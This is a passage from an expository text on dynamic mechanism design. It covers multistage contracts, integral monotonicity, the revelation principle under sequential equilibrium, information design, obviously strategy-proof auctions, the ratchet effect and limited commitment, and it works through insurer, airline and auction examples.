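If he has falsely said that he finds town driving easy, he must also misreport his route to get the contract that suits him. Suppose the insurer offers a first-day discount to those who say "town is easy", perhaps because their insurance claims cost less. Any discount then leads him to lie at both stages, although a check of one-stage deviations would allow a discount of up to 4, the gap between 2 and −2.

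No payments could make him honest after his first lie, because he would report honestly only if the strong contract cost at least 4 more than the basic one on a motorway route and at least 4 less on a town route. Yet without the discount, the plan induces honesty in everyone who has not lied. More generally, Pavan and colleagues point out that outside Markov environments, a principal who insists on strongly truthful strategies may rule out plans she could otherwise carry out.

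Here the insurer can solve the problem by changing her second question to "Will you find the new route easy?". The answer contains everything that matters for the driver's later payoff, so the environment is now Markov. A driver who lied on the first day answers it honestly, and the one-stage check correctly shows that the insurer cannot offer a discount. Asking for the whole history makes any environment Markov, because the history itself becomes the current type. But the type is then no longer a single number, which makes it harder to tell which plans the principal can carry out.

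### Why late information leaves fewer lies

An agent who learns in stages has to commit to his first report before he knows what his second will be, which helps the principal. If all travellers facing the airline's menu already knew their values when they booked, those in either group with values above 1.5 would buy the ticket without a refund, and nobody else would buy anything. Half of the travellers would buy, earning the airline 0.5 each, so its profit would be 1/4 instead of 2/3. Charging everyone 2 would raise the profit to 1/3, and no other menu would do better.

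A business traveller who knows when he books that his value is 2.5 can safely claim to be a leisure traveller and save 0.25. If he doesn't yet know his value, he risks paying 1.5 for a seat that turns out to be worth 0.3 to him. The airline therefore has to make the refundable ticket attractive only on average over his possible values, not for each one.

This is why Pavan and colleagues find that a principal can carry out more plans when the agent's information arrives over time than when the agent has all of it at the start. The conditions necessary for honesty in the sequential case are also necessary when the agent knows everything at the start, but they are no longer sufficient.

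### Integral monotonicity

When a driver's type is a single number θ and the contract has one stage, the principal must not assign more effort to drivers with a higher θ. With several stages, the principal can offset too much effort at one stage with less at another.

Let a driver's later type be θ₂ = γθ₁ + ε, where ε is a shock that does not depend on θ₁, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of his first type persists. His total payoff is his payments minus θ₁Q₁ + θ₂Q₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the effort costs before θ scales them. Both can depend on his reports. Let V(θ₁) be the expected payoff of an honest driver. If his θ₁ were slightly higher, his trial would be more inconvenient in proportion to Q₁, and his later driving in proportion to γQ₂. The envelope formula therefore becomes

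V′(θ₁) = −[Q₁(θ₁) + γ E Q₂(θ₁, θ₂)].

Pavan and colleagues call the general version of γ the *impulse response*, meaning the effect of a small change in today's type on later types. They prefer this term to the older "informativeness". If θ₂ = θ₁ + ε, the impulse response is 1 even when the shocks ε are so large that θ₁ is a poor forecast of θ₂.

The formula also gives the driver's rent from his private information. If γ = 0, only the effort in the trial adds to this rent. Neither he nor the insurer knows at signing what he will learn later, so she can charge him in advance for the expected value of that information.

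Now let W(θ₁; r) be the expected payoff of a driver who reports r on the first day and is honest afterwards. For a driver whose true type is r, this is just V(r). The loss from the lie is therefore the difference between the two slopes, added up from r to θ₁, and honesty requires

∫ [V′(s) − W′(s; r)] ds ≥ 0, with s running from r to θ₁,

where W′ is the slope in the true type. This is *integral monotonicity*. Pavan and colleagues prove that, in a Markov environment with smooth enough payoffs and types, a principal can find payments that make honesty a best choice exactly when the condition holds at every stage. With the payments they construct, honesty is also best after lies. Their result extends Rochet's condition for a single stage.

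Integral monotonicity is awkward to check directly, but a simpler condition implies it. In the example, the condition is that the weighted effort Q₁ + γEQ₂ never rises with the reported θ₁, whatever the true θ₁ is, and that Q₂ never rises with the reported θ₂. An insurer could then ask for more effort in the trial from drivers with θ₁ = 3 than from those with θ₁ = 2, which was impossible in a single stage. If reporting 3 instead of 2 raises Q₁ by 1, it must lower EQ₂ by at least 1/γ to meet the condition. That cut is 2 if half of the type persists and 1 if the type is fixed, but no cut is large enough if nothing persists.

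The simple condition covers both stages together, so it is not enough for the first-stage decision to increase with the buyer's initial value. In the model of Guo and colleagues, a buyer who tries more of the good learns its value more precisely but has less left to buy afterwards, so a larger trial can reduce the total he expects to consume. A larger trial is therefore not always worth more to a buyer with a higher initial value. Guo and colleagues construct a rule that gives more optimistic buyers larger trials and show that no payments can make buyers report honestly under it.

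The most profitable rule does induce honesty, but the proof has to use the fact that the rule is the most profitable. The rule is a menu, much like the choice between leasing a car and buying it outright. Each option has a price for an initial share of the good and a price per unit for the rest, and options with a larger initial share have a lower price for the rest. When initial values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the correction follows a standard normal distribution, buyers with initial values below about 0.43 get nothing. Those just above that value try about 40% of the good. A buyer with initial value v₁ can then buy the rest at 1 − v₁ per unit.

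### When checking neighbouring types is not enough

Economists usually look for the best contract with a shortcut called the *first-order approach*. They require only that no type gains by pretending to be the type next to it, solve that problem, and then check whether the solution satisfies the other conditions for honesty. It usually does in a single stage, but often does not when there are several. *Optimal dynamic contracting* (Battaglini and Lamba, 2019) shows this for a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer.

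They list the cases in which the shortcut is known to work. If the buyer's type is drawn afresh each period, the seller offers the best one-stage contract at first and the efficient quantities from then on. If the type never changes, she repeats the best one-stage contract every period and gains nothing from asking again. The shortcut also works if there are only two types, or if the type follows an equation like the one for θ₂ above. With such an equation, the amount by which the seller undersupplies the buyer shrinks each period to γ times its previous size.

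Problems can arise with only three types. Consider their formulas applied to a buyer who values each unit at 3, 4 or 5, so a higher type now means a higher value for each unit. All three values are equally likely at first. In the second period, the buyer keeps the same value with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. Producing q units costs the seller q²/2, so the efficient quantity equals the buyer's value. The first-order approach gives these quantities.

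| First report | First quantity | Later quantity at value 3 | At value 4 | At value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.125 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A buyer whose later value is 4 gets 4 units if he first reported 3, but only 3.125 if he first reported 4. The seller reduces the quantity after a first report of 4 to discourage buyers who start at 5 from claiming 4. A buyer who starts at 5 will probably still be at 5 in the second period, when his gain is larger the more the seller gives to buyers at 4. A similar cut after a first report of 3 would not stop a buyer at 4 from claiming 3, because buyers who start at 3 and at 4 are equally likely to move up to 5.

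Let the second period count w times as much as the first. A buyer with value 5 gets 4 + 3.0625w if he is honest and the same if he reports 4, so the contract passes the check on neighbouring types. If he skips a type by reporting 3 and is honest afterwards, he gets 2 + 3.675w, which beats honesty throughout when w exceeds about 3.3. With w = 4, he gets 16.7 by reporting 3 and 16.25 by being honest.

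Battaglini and Lamba prove that, with three or more types and all but exceptional patterns of change, the contract from the first-order approach fails to induce honesty once the parties deal with each other often enough. Frequent dealings make the future count for more and the type more persistent from one meeting to the next. Several studies that use the first-order approach for taxes or pay check the remaining conditions by computer for only a sample of cases, so they could miss such a failure.

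The seller can instead restrict herself to contracts in which a higher report, past or present, never lowers the quantity, a rule that the quantities in the table break in the column for value 4. These contracts always induce honesty if she sets the payments by the envelope formula, and the best of them is easy to find. Battaglini and Lamba show that its average profit approaches the highest possible as the buyer becomes more patient or his type more persistent, the conditions under which the first-order approach fails.

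## Several agents who act in sequence

When two drivers share the insured car in turn, what the second one thinks happened earlier depends partly on what the insurer tells him.

Game theorists model this kind of communication with a *mediator*, a device that collects private reports and sends private messages at every stage. It has no stake in the outcome, so it will follow any plan the principal gives it. Under *direct communication*, each player tells the mediator at each stage what he has just done and learned, and the mediator replies by recommending an action. Players report both because the mediator may not be able to see either.

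### Personal mediators

Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, showed that the revelation principle holds for Nash equilibrium in games with several stages. If players can achieve an outcome in a Nash equilibrium with some system of messages, they can also achieve it with direct communication in which everyone is honest and obedient.

The proof gives each player an imaginary *personal mediator*, a program that the player writes himself.

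1. At each stage, the player tells the program what he has done and learned.
2. The program sends the central mediator whatever message the player's old strategy called for, and receives the reply.
3. The program tells the player which action his old strategy called for.

Lying to his own program cannot help the player. He could have got the same result by using a different strategy in the old game, and his old strategy was already a best response. If all the programs are merged with the central mediator into one device, the player can no longer rewrite his program. He then has fewer ways to deviate, so honesty and obedience are still best. This is Myerson's 1982 argument for hidden actions, repeated at every stage. Sugaya and Wolitzky considered the existing proofs convincing but informal, and wrote out a formal one.

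### Threats that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium is a weak requirement when players move in turn, because it allows threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose that taking care lowers the first driver's payoff by 2. The second driver sees how the first one drove and can then cancel the shared policy, which lowers each driver's payoff by 10. The second driver threatens to cancel if the first is careless, so the first takes care. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium, since the second driver never has to cancel and so loses nothing by making the threat. But if the first driver were careless anyway, the second would lose 10 by cancelling and nothing by keeping the policy, so the first has no reason to believe the threat.

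David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed *sequential equilibrium* in 1982 to exclude such threats. It requires each player's plan to be a best choice at every point he could reach, given his beliefs there, including points reached only after someone has deviated.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine a player's beliefs off the equilibrium path, because events there have probability zero. Under *Kreps–Wilson consistency*, we suppose that every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability, so every event is possible and Bayes' rule gives a belief everywhere. The permitted beliefs are the limits of these beliefs as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero.

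This leaves a lot of freedom, because the probabilities of some mistakes can shrink to zero faster than others. If the first driver is careless with probability 1/k and unplugs the device with probability 1/k², then at k = 100 carelessness is 100 times as likely as unplugging. As k grows, a second driver who learns that one of the two happened approaches certainty that it was carelessness. But a player's mistakes cannot depend on anything he did not know when he made them.

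### An example with three periods

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the revelation principle can fail for sequential equilibrium. Their opening example has two players and a mediator that also takes an action.

1. In period 1, Player 1 chooses A, B or C.
2. In period 2, Player 1 privately sees a signal, which is n or p with equal probability. The mediator chooses A or B.
3. In period 3, Player 2 and the mediator learn whether the mediator's choice matched Player 1's. Player 2 then either punishes Player 1 or does not.

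Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if Player 2 punishes him, and loses 3 if he chose C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing, unless Player 1 chose C and saw p, in which case Player 2 loses nothing.

The mediator never chooses C, so Player 1 always mismatches when he plays C, but his total payoff is still at most −2. A and B always give him at least −1, so he would choose C only by mistake.

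The goal is for Player 1 and the mediator to choose the same letter, A half the time and B half the time, and for Player 2 never to punish. A direct Nash equilibrium achieves this. The mediator tosses a coin, recommends the resulting letter to Player 1, chooses the same letter itself, and recommends that Player 2 punish any mismatch. Player 1 gets 0 if he obeys and 1 − 1 = 0 if he switches to the other letter, so he gains nothing by switching.

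Without the punishment he would get 1 by switching, so deterring him requires Player 2 to be willing to punish a mismatch. In a sequential equilibrium, Player 2 punishes only if he is certain that Player 1 chose C and saw p.

### Why Player 2 cannot be certain

Suppose Player 1 chose C by mistake after the mediator recommended A. Under direct communication, he should then honestly report that he chose C and which signal he saw. The mismatch and the loss of 3 are already settled, so he cares only about the chance of punishment. If reporting "C and p" led to punishment more often than reporting "C and n", he would report n whichever signal he had seen. To keep him honest, the mediator has to recommend punishment equally often after both reports.

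Player 1 chose C before he saw the signal, so his mistake is equally likely to occur with n or p. When Player 2 receives the recommendation to punish, he can therefore put a probability of at most 1/2 on "C and p", and less if Player 1 might have switched from A to B. Even at 1/2, Player 2 would lose 0.5 on average by punishing, so he refuses.

The mediator cannot avoid this problem by never recommending punishment after a report of C, because Player 1 could then choose A or B at random, claim to have chosen C, and get 1/2 on average. The mediator also cannot recommend C, because Player 1 would never choose it willingly and obedience must be a best choice after every recommendation, including those the mediator sends by mistake.

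### The free pass

The solution is to let the mediator send Player 1 one more message, a "free pass", which means that the mediator will almost certainly not have him punished. In equilibrium the mediator never sends it, so it appears only among the vanishing mistakes, which work as follows for a large number k.

- The mediator sends the pass with probability 1/k, and otherwise recommends A or B as before.
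- After a pass, the mediator and Player 1 each choose A or B at random, except that Player 1 chooses C by mistake with probability 1/k.
- In period 3, the mediator ignores the report of a player with a pass with probability 1 − 1/k and recommends no punishment. With probability 1/k it reads the report, and recommends punishment if the report is "C and p".
- After an ordinary recommendation, Player 1 makes each possible mistake with probability only 1/k⁴.

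Player 1 has no reason to lie, because with a pass his report almost never matters, and without one the mediator recommends punishment after any mismatch, whatever he reports.

Suppose that Player 2 sees a mismatch and the mediator recommends punishment. One possible explanation is that Player 1 disobeyed an ordinary recommendation, which has a probability of about 2/k⁴ because there are two wrong choices. The other is that Player 1 had a pass, chose C by mistake and saw p, and the mediator read his report. This requires three events of probability 1/k each and a signal of probability 1/2, so its probability is 1/(2k³). At k = 100, the probability is about one in 50 million for the first explanation and one in 2 million for the second. Both are extremely unlikely, but Player 2 only has to compare them, and the second is about 25 times as likely.

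| k | Probability Player 2 puts on "C and p" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

In the limit the probability is 1, so Player 2 is willing to punish, Player 1 has no reason to switch letters, and the players reach the target outcome.

The pass works because it has no threat behind it. In this target, the recommendations A and B both need a threat behind them, so neither can serve as the pass. If the target were for both agents always to choose A, the mediator could use a rare recommendation of B as the pass, and direct communication would be enough.

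The mediator could also use the recommendation "C" as a code word for the pass, as long as Player 1 understood that he should not obey it. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore extend the example to a larger game, in which the mediator needs "C" for its literal meaning. In that game, no reinterpretation of the direct messages is enough, and the mediator needs an extra message.

### Codominated actions

The free pass could justify the punishment only because Player 2 was willing to punish in some event, however unlikely. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, had already found the general condition. An action is *codominated* if no belief that fits everything a player has seen himself, and that rules out anyone taking a codominated action later, could make him willing to take it.

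The definition refers to itself, so the calculation works backwards from the last stage. In the example, punishing after a match is codominated, because a match proves that Player 1 did not choose C, but punishing after a mismatch is not codominated, because Player 2 could believe "C and p". In period 1, C is codominated for Player 1.

A set of actions is codominated if, whenever the mediator might recommend some of them, at least one player would gain by disobeying. The test applies to all the players' actions together. Player 2 can explain a mismatch by supposing that Player 1 has already made a codominated choice, but he cannot expect anyone to make one in future.

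Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem is that an outcome can be achieved in sequential equilibrium with some communication system if and only if it can be achieved in a direct Nash equilibrium where no player takes a codominated action, on or off the equilibrium path. The mediator needs at most one extra message per player at each stage.

So a designer can still use direct mechanisms alone to calculate which outcomes are possible, even if she needs the extra message to implement them. She finds the codominated actions, deletes them from the game, and looks for honest and obedient Nash equilibria in the remaining game. As with hidden actions in a single stage, the conditions for these equilibria are linear.

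The deletion matters because it can rule out a Nash equilibrium outcome. Suppose punishing always lowered Player 2's payoff by 1, even after "C and p". The target would still be a Nash equilibrium outcome, but punishment would now also be codominated after a mismatch. Without any threat, Player 1 could choose A or B at random and get at least 1/2 on average, so no communication system could hold him to the 0 he gets in the target. The second driver's threat to cancel the policy fails for the same reason.

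Myerson had proved a similar theorem for his own concept, *sequential communication equilibrium*, in which no player ever expects to gain by manipulating his reports or actions, even after events of probability zero. His concept allows the mediator's mistakes to be correlated with players' mistakes it doesn't know about. In the example, the mediator could recommend punishment by mistake exactly when Player 1 had chosen C and seen p, without being told. Kreps–Wilson consistency rules out this correlation, so the mediator has to learn about the mistake from an honest report, which the free pass makes safe. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the two concepts nevertheless allow the same outcomes.

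### Where direct communication is enough

In several kinds of game, direct communication can deliver every outcome that is possible in sequential equilibrium.

- *A single agent.* With one driver and a committed insurer, any surprise that the contract rules out must follow from something the driver did himself. If his plan after his own deviation is not a best choice, he can replace it with one that is, without affecting anyone else's incentives.
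- *Undetectable deviations.* The same reasoning works with several players if no player can ever be sure that another has deviated.
- *Pure hidden information.* The players only report, and the mediator chooses the outcome, as in an auction.
- *Pure hidden action.* The players' payoffs add up over the periods, and what they observe tells them about past actions but does not affect anyone's payoff. Repeated games with a fixed number of rounds and no private information are an example.
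- *Social learning.* Each player acts only once, and his payoff depends on his own action and an unknown state of the world, but not on what the others do. An example is a series of customers who each try a product after hearing about earlier experiences.

In all of these except pure hidden action, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome, so the designer does not need to look for codominated actions.

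The result for pure hidden information matters for much of the literature on information that arrives over time. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, researchers in this field often cite Myerson's 1986 paper and then study only direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that they lose nothing. Their example is a paper by Pavan and colleagues, in which agents report types and take no hidden actions. The restriction loses nothing in games like that. The difficulty arises only in games with several agents, several stages, and both hidden information and hidden actions. The shared car is such a game if each driver knows his own θ and the insurer cannot see how either drives.

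Townsend's method asks agents to report their whole history at every stage, so that any who lied earlier can correct their reports. In these games, it adds no implementable outcomes and only makes the incentive conditions easier to write down.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers games with finitely many types, actions and periods. Many papers on dynamic contracts assume a continuum of types to use the envelope formula, and sequential equilibrium has no settled definition in that setting. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, in finite games, the revelation principle holds with no extra message for a more permissive concept, *conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. They conjecture that the principle also holds for this concept in infinite games. The concept does not require different players' mistakes to be independent, so Player 2 can believe that Player 1's mistake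 and the mediator's are correlated.

The players must also believe that the mediator can make mistakes. Player 2 accepts the story about the free pass only because he thinks the mediator might have sent one by mistake. He would have no reason to accept it if the mediator were a computer program that everyone trusted to be free of errors. Gerardi and Myerson, in *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication*, study one-stage games with private types and find that ruling out the mediator's mistakes does not change the set of possible outcomes if there are three or more players, but can shrink it if there are two. In the multistage setting, the results for a single agent, undetectable deviations and social learning hold even if the mediator never makes mistakes.

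### When the designer only supplies information

A designer who controls neither payments nor decisions may still be able to choose what the players learn. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, ask which outcomes she can bring about in a given game by letting players observe additional signals. They imagine a mediator that knows everything that has happened so far and recommends an action to each player at every stage. The possible outcomes are those in which players who have always obeyed want to keep obeying. The proof adds a player who knows everything and reports it to the mediator, then applies the revelation principle of Forges and Myerson.

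In their first example, Player 1 chooses T or B, and Player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing Player 1's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | less than 1, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With no extra information, Player 1 chooses B because it is better for him whether Player 2 chooses L or R. Player 2 expects this and chooses R, so both get 1. If the designer lets Player 2 see the first move, he answers T with L and B with R. Player 1 therefore chooses T, and both get 2.

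A designer who wants the highest payoff for Player 1 can do better by revealing only part of what happened. The mediator recommends T or B to Player 1 with equal probability. It then recommends L to Player 2 if Player 1 obeyed and R if he did not. If Player 2 is told L, he thinks T and B are equally likely, so he expects 1 from either L or R and is willing to obey. Player 1 gets 3 by obeying B. He gets 2 by obeying T, and switching to B would give him only 1 because Player 2 would then choose R. His average payoff is 5/2. No information policy could give Player 1 more, since Player 2 can guarantee himself 1 by choosing R.

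If Player 2 moves first instead, the payoff table is the same, but the outcome is B and R whatever the designer does. Player 2 can no longer respond to Player 1's move, so Player 1 always chooses B. To achieve 5/2, the mediator therefore has to give its recommendations as the game unfolds rather than hand each player a complete plan at the start.

### Auctions that sealed bids cannot replace

The order of moves can also matter because of how players reason. Suppose a traveller who values an upgrade at $60 is bidding in a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding $60 is a dominant strategy, but to see that it is never worse than bidding $80, for example, he has to compare the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids. If he compares only the worst outcome of bidding $60 with the best outcome of bidding $80, then $80 may look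 better, because he could lose the auction by bidding $60 and win the upgrade for free by bidding $80.

In an ascending auction, the price rises and bidders drop out until one is left. At a price of $40, the traveller gets 0 if he drops out, and at worst 0 if he stays in and plans to drop out at $60. At a price of $60, he gets 0 if he drops out, and at best 0 if he stays in. He can see the right choice at each point without thinking through what his rivals might do.

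Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a deviation first departs from it, the best possible outcome from deviating is no better than the worst possible outcome from following the strategy. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every player has such a strategy. Li shows that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a player with limited reasoning ability, of a kind he defines, can recognise it as dominant. In laboratory experiments, people are substantially more likely to play their dominant strategy in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions.

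The usual proof of the revelation principle would replace the clock with a device that asks each traveller for his value and bids on his behalf. The result is the sealed-bid auction, in which reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy but not an obviously dominant one.

Xiong (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, identifies which solution concepts allow this replacement. He studies agents who know all their private information at the start but may reveal it in turn. Roughly, the replacement works if a choice that is best in each of several cases is still best when the agent does not know which case he is in. Xiong calls this property *additivity*. It holds for dominant strategies, for perfect Bayesian equilibrium (where agents compare average payoffs), and for a rule under which each agent compares only the worst outcomes of his options.

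Obvious dominance lacks the property. Suppose the traveller's highest rival bids either $20 or $70.

| Highest rival bid | Traveller bids $60 | Traveller bids $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | gains 40 | gains 40 |
| $70 | gains 0 | loses 10 |

In each row, bidding $60 does at least as well as bidding $80. But across the rows, the worst outcome of bidding $60 is 0 and the best outcome of bidding $80 is a gain of $40, so bidding $60 is not obviously dominant. The clock auction avoids this problem because the two strategies first differ when the price reaches $60, and by then the $20 row has been ruled out.

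A weaker version of the revelation principle still holds. In *gradual revelation* mechanisms, players disclose their information in steps, as in a clock auction, where bidders reveal at each price whether their value is higher. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) proves that if any mechanism makes a rule obviously strategy-proof, some gradual revelation mechanism also does, and honesty is the obviously dominant strategy in it. According to *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021), the designer also needs to consider only mechanisms in which players take turns making public announcements.

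The designer still has to search among many possible sequences of questions, whereas under the ordinary revelation principle she has only one direct mechanism to check for each rule. Xiong removes this search. He uses only the rule and the players' preferences to construct a process in which each player separates two of his possible types only when honesty passes the obvious comparison. An obviously strategy-proof mechanism for the rule exists exactly when this process ends with every type revealed.

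## Principals who cannot commit to later stages

A mediator carries out its plan to the end, whatever it learns on the way, but an insurer who sets a new price every six months is not bound by a plan. She can use anything a driver has shown or told her when she writes his next contract, and he knows this when he decides what to reveal.

Suppose each unit of care is worth 6 to the insurer. After the trial, she cannot see how much care the driver takes. As in the claims example, she can offer him an incentive per unit of care in return for a fee, and he can refuse. If she is sure of his type, her best offer is an incentive of 6 and a fee equal to his whole gain from it. That fee is 9 for a driver with θ = 2 and 6 for one with θ = 3.

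If the trial incentive is also 6, a driver with θ = 2 loses 1 by taking care 2 in the trial instead of 3. The insurer then mistakes him for a driver with θ = 3 and charges him 6, so he keeps 3 and ends up 2 ahead. Because a better score now raises the fee, drivers take too little care in the trial, whereas they took too much when a better score raised the later incentive.

### The ratchet effect

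Economists call this the *ratchet effect* because good performance raises what the principal demands next time. It was familiar in planned economies, where factories produced less than they could to avoid harder targets. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories so as not to look too productive.

Early models, such as *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), took the rule for revising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, let the planner choose a new scheme in each of two periods, without committing to the second in advance. She pays a firm a lump sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and the firm is either efficient or inefficient. She never leaves an inefficient firm any profit in the second period, so that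 firm maximizes its first-period profit. An efficient firm weighs the profit it loses in the first period by producing as little as an inefficient firm against the profit it can keep in the second if the planner mistakes it for one.

The more often efficient firms hide, the less the principal believes that low output means low efficiency, and the less profit her next scheme leaves to the firms in hiding. If hiding is more profitable than revealing even when every efficient firm hides, they all hide and she learns nothing. If hiding is less profitable even when she takes low output as proof of inefficiency, they all reveal themselves. In between, efficient firms hide with the probability that makes hiding and revealing equally profitable.

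The planner can make hiding less attractive by raising the first bonus. In the journal version, Freixas and colleagues (1985) report that she may set it above the level that would be best in a single period. The insurer can do the same. At a trial incentive of u₁, a driver with θ = 2 loses u₁²/36 by imitating θ = 3, so the insurer has to raise u₁ to about 10.4 before this loss reaches the 3 he would gain. If the worse driver had θ = 2.1 instead of 3, she would have to raise it to about 27.5, because moving the types closer together shrinks the loss from pretending much faster than it shrinks the gain.

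### How much separation is possible

The insurer could instead pay a bonus for care of 3. A driver with θ = 2 needs a bonus of at least 2 to reveal his type. But a driver with θ = 3 loses 1.5 by taking care 3, so he would collect the bonus and then refuse the next contract, which has a fee of 9 and is worth 6 to him. At these levels of care, no bonus separates the two types.

In general, let types θ < θ′ reveal themselves by taking care a and a′ in the trial. The better driver must not gain by hiding, and the worse one must not gain by taking the better one's payment and leaving. Adding the two conditions gives

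φ(a) − φ(a′) ≥ 18/(θθ′).

For θ = 2 and θ = 3, the effort costs must differ by at least 3. Care levels of 3 and 2 give a difference of only 2.5, but levels of 3.2 and 2 would be enough. With more types in between, each neighbouring pair needs its own gap, and the gaps add up. The table assumes equally spaced types.

| Number of types from 2 to 3 | Smallest total gap in effort cost | Least trial care for θ = 2 |
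|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 11 | 30 | 7.7 |
| 101 | 300 | 24.5 |

The last column assumes that the driver with θ = 3 takes no care. If every θ between 2 and 3 is possible, no range of care is wide enough.

Laffont and Tirole studied a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. She sees the project's cost but not the firm's efficiency or effort. If she could commit to the second-period scheme in advance, she would offer the best one-period scheme twice and ignore what she learned in the first period. They proved that if she cannot commit, no first-period scheme makes every type of firm reveal its efficiency. This is because a firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing in the first period and gains a second-period profit proportional to the difference in efficiency.

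The proof depends on the firm's freedom to leave. In most signalling models, the loss from being overrated is about as large as the gain from being underrated. Here an overrated firm can leave and lose nothing, so no payment can deter firms from both overstating and understating their type.

Firms of different efficiency can still be partly separated when the regulator cannot commit. Laffont and Tirole study equilibria in which firms sort themselves into bands, with one cost level for each band. If effort e costs the firm αe²/2 and the second period counts δ times as much as the first, any two cost levels in use must be at least δ/α apart. When the regulator is already fairly sure of the firm's efficiency, the benefit of separating firms does not justify so large a gap. Her best choice is then either to set almost every firm the same target or to use a very complicated scheme in which firms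 of very different efficiency still choose the same cost. Laffont and Tirole could not prove that a single target is always best.

In their example with quadratic effort costs and uniformly distributed types, a single target makes the least efficient firms work harder in the first period than a fully informed regulator would ask. This happens because the regulator, who cannot observe types, sets the target tight enough to limit shirking by the efficient firms.

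### A price now and a price later

A pricing problem is the simplest example of what a principal loses when she cannot commit. A seller offers a service in each of two periods at no cost to herself. The buyer values it at 1 or 3 with equal probability, and his value is the same in both periods.

If the seller can commit, she charges 3 both times. Half of buyers pay, so she expects 1.5 each time and 3 in total. Charging 1 both times would bring in 2.

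If the seller cannot commit, her second price depends on what she believes by then. Let μ be the probability she gives to the buyer's value being 3. A price of 3 brings in 3μ on average and a price of 1 brings in 1, so she charges 3 if μ is above 1/3 and 1 if it is below.

If only the buyers with value 3 are to buy at her first price p, then p can be at most 1. A buyer with value 3 who buys gets 3 − p now and nothing later, because she will charge him 3. If he refuses, he gets nothing now, but she takes him for a buyer with value 1 and charges him 1 later, which leaves him 2. So he buys only if 3 − p is at least 2.

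At a price between 1 and 3, some buyers with value 3 buy and some wait. If they all bought, the seller would charge 1 after a refusal, so each would rather wait. If they all waited, she would still think the two values equally likely and charge 3 later, so waiting would gain them nothing. In equilibrium, half of them buy, and the other half refuse along with everyone with value 1. Refusers are then twice as likely to have value 1 as value 3, so μ is 1/3 after a refusal and the seller is willing to charge either 1 or 3. She charges 1 just often enough to make waiting as good as buying for buyers with value 3.

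The seller earns p/4 from first-period sales, 3/4 later from those who bought, and 3/4 later from those who did not. The last amount is 3/4 because both prices bring in 1 on average at μ = 1/3. Her total revenue is 1.5 + p/4, which reaches its maximum of 2.25 at p = 3.

If the seller chooses a first-period price of 1, everyone buys and she learns nothing about the buyer's type. She still thinks the odds are even, so she charges 3 in the second period. This earns her 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is the most she can get from posted prices but 0.5 less than she would get with commitment.

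This changes if the second period counts half as much as the first. A buyer with value 3 then gains only 1 by waiting, so a first price of 2 separates the buyers. The seller's total is 2, compared with 1.75 if she charges 1 and then 3, and 2.25 if she can commit.

### Reports that are sometimes false

The seller could ask the buyer for his value instead of setting prices, but the standard revelation principle no longer helps her, because its proof requires her to ignore what his answer reveals. Bester and Strausz (2001) showed in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that part of the principle still holds with a single agent. The principal can still use a mechanism whose only messages are types, and reporting truthfully is still a best choice for every type, but the agent may have to misreport his type some of the time.

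They illustrate this with a worker who is type 1 or type 2 with equal odds. The principal can commit to a wage for each report but not to the speed y at which she will then make him work. His work is worth 10y − y² to her if he is type 1 and 10y − y²/4 if he is type 2, and it costs him y²/5 or y²/6, respectively. The table compares four arrangements, listing the terms for report "1" first.

| Arrangement | Wages | Speeds | Her payoff |
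|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to speeds | 3.3 and 24.5 | 4.1 and 12 | 40.1 |
| Everyone honest | 5 and 67.5 | 5 and 20 | 26.25 |
| No reports | 12.8 | 8 | 27.2 |
| Type 1 says "2" half the time | 5 and 20 | 5 and 10 | 27.5 |

Once the principal is sure that a worker is type 2, she will make him work at speed 20, so he demands a very high wage to admit his type. When some type 1 workers also say "2", she thinks a worker who says "2" has a one in three chance of being type 1, and her best choice is then speed 10. A type 1 worker gets a payoff of 0 from either report, so he is willing to lie half the time.

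*Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) explains how the proof works. In any mechanism, however many messages it has, the beliefs the principal forms after each message average to her original belief. By Carathéodory's theorem, with n types, at most n of these beliefs are needed to produce that average. With two types, for example, beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each occurring a third of the time, average 0.5, and so do 0.2 and 0.8 with equal weight.

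The principal therefore drops the extra messages and lets the agent use the remaining ones more often. Each message still leads to the same belief and so to the same later action, and each type still uses only messages that were best for him. The principal's payoff does not fall. If it did, reweighting the messages slightly the other way would raise it, and the original equilibrium would not have been efficient. With n messages left for n types, she can name each message after a type who sometimes sends it.

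With a continuum of types, a belief has infinitely many dimensions, and Carathéodory's theorem gives no such limit.

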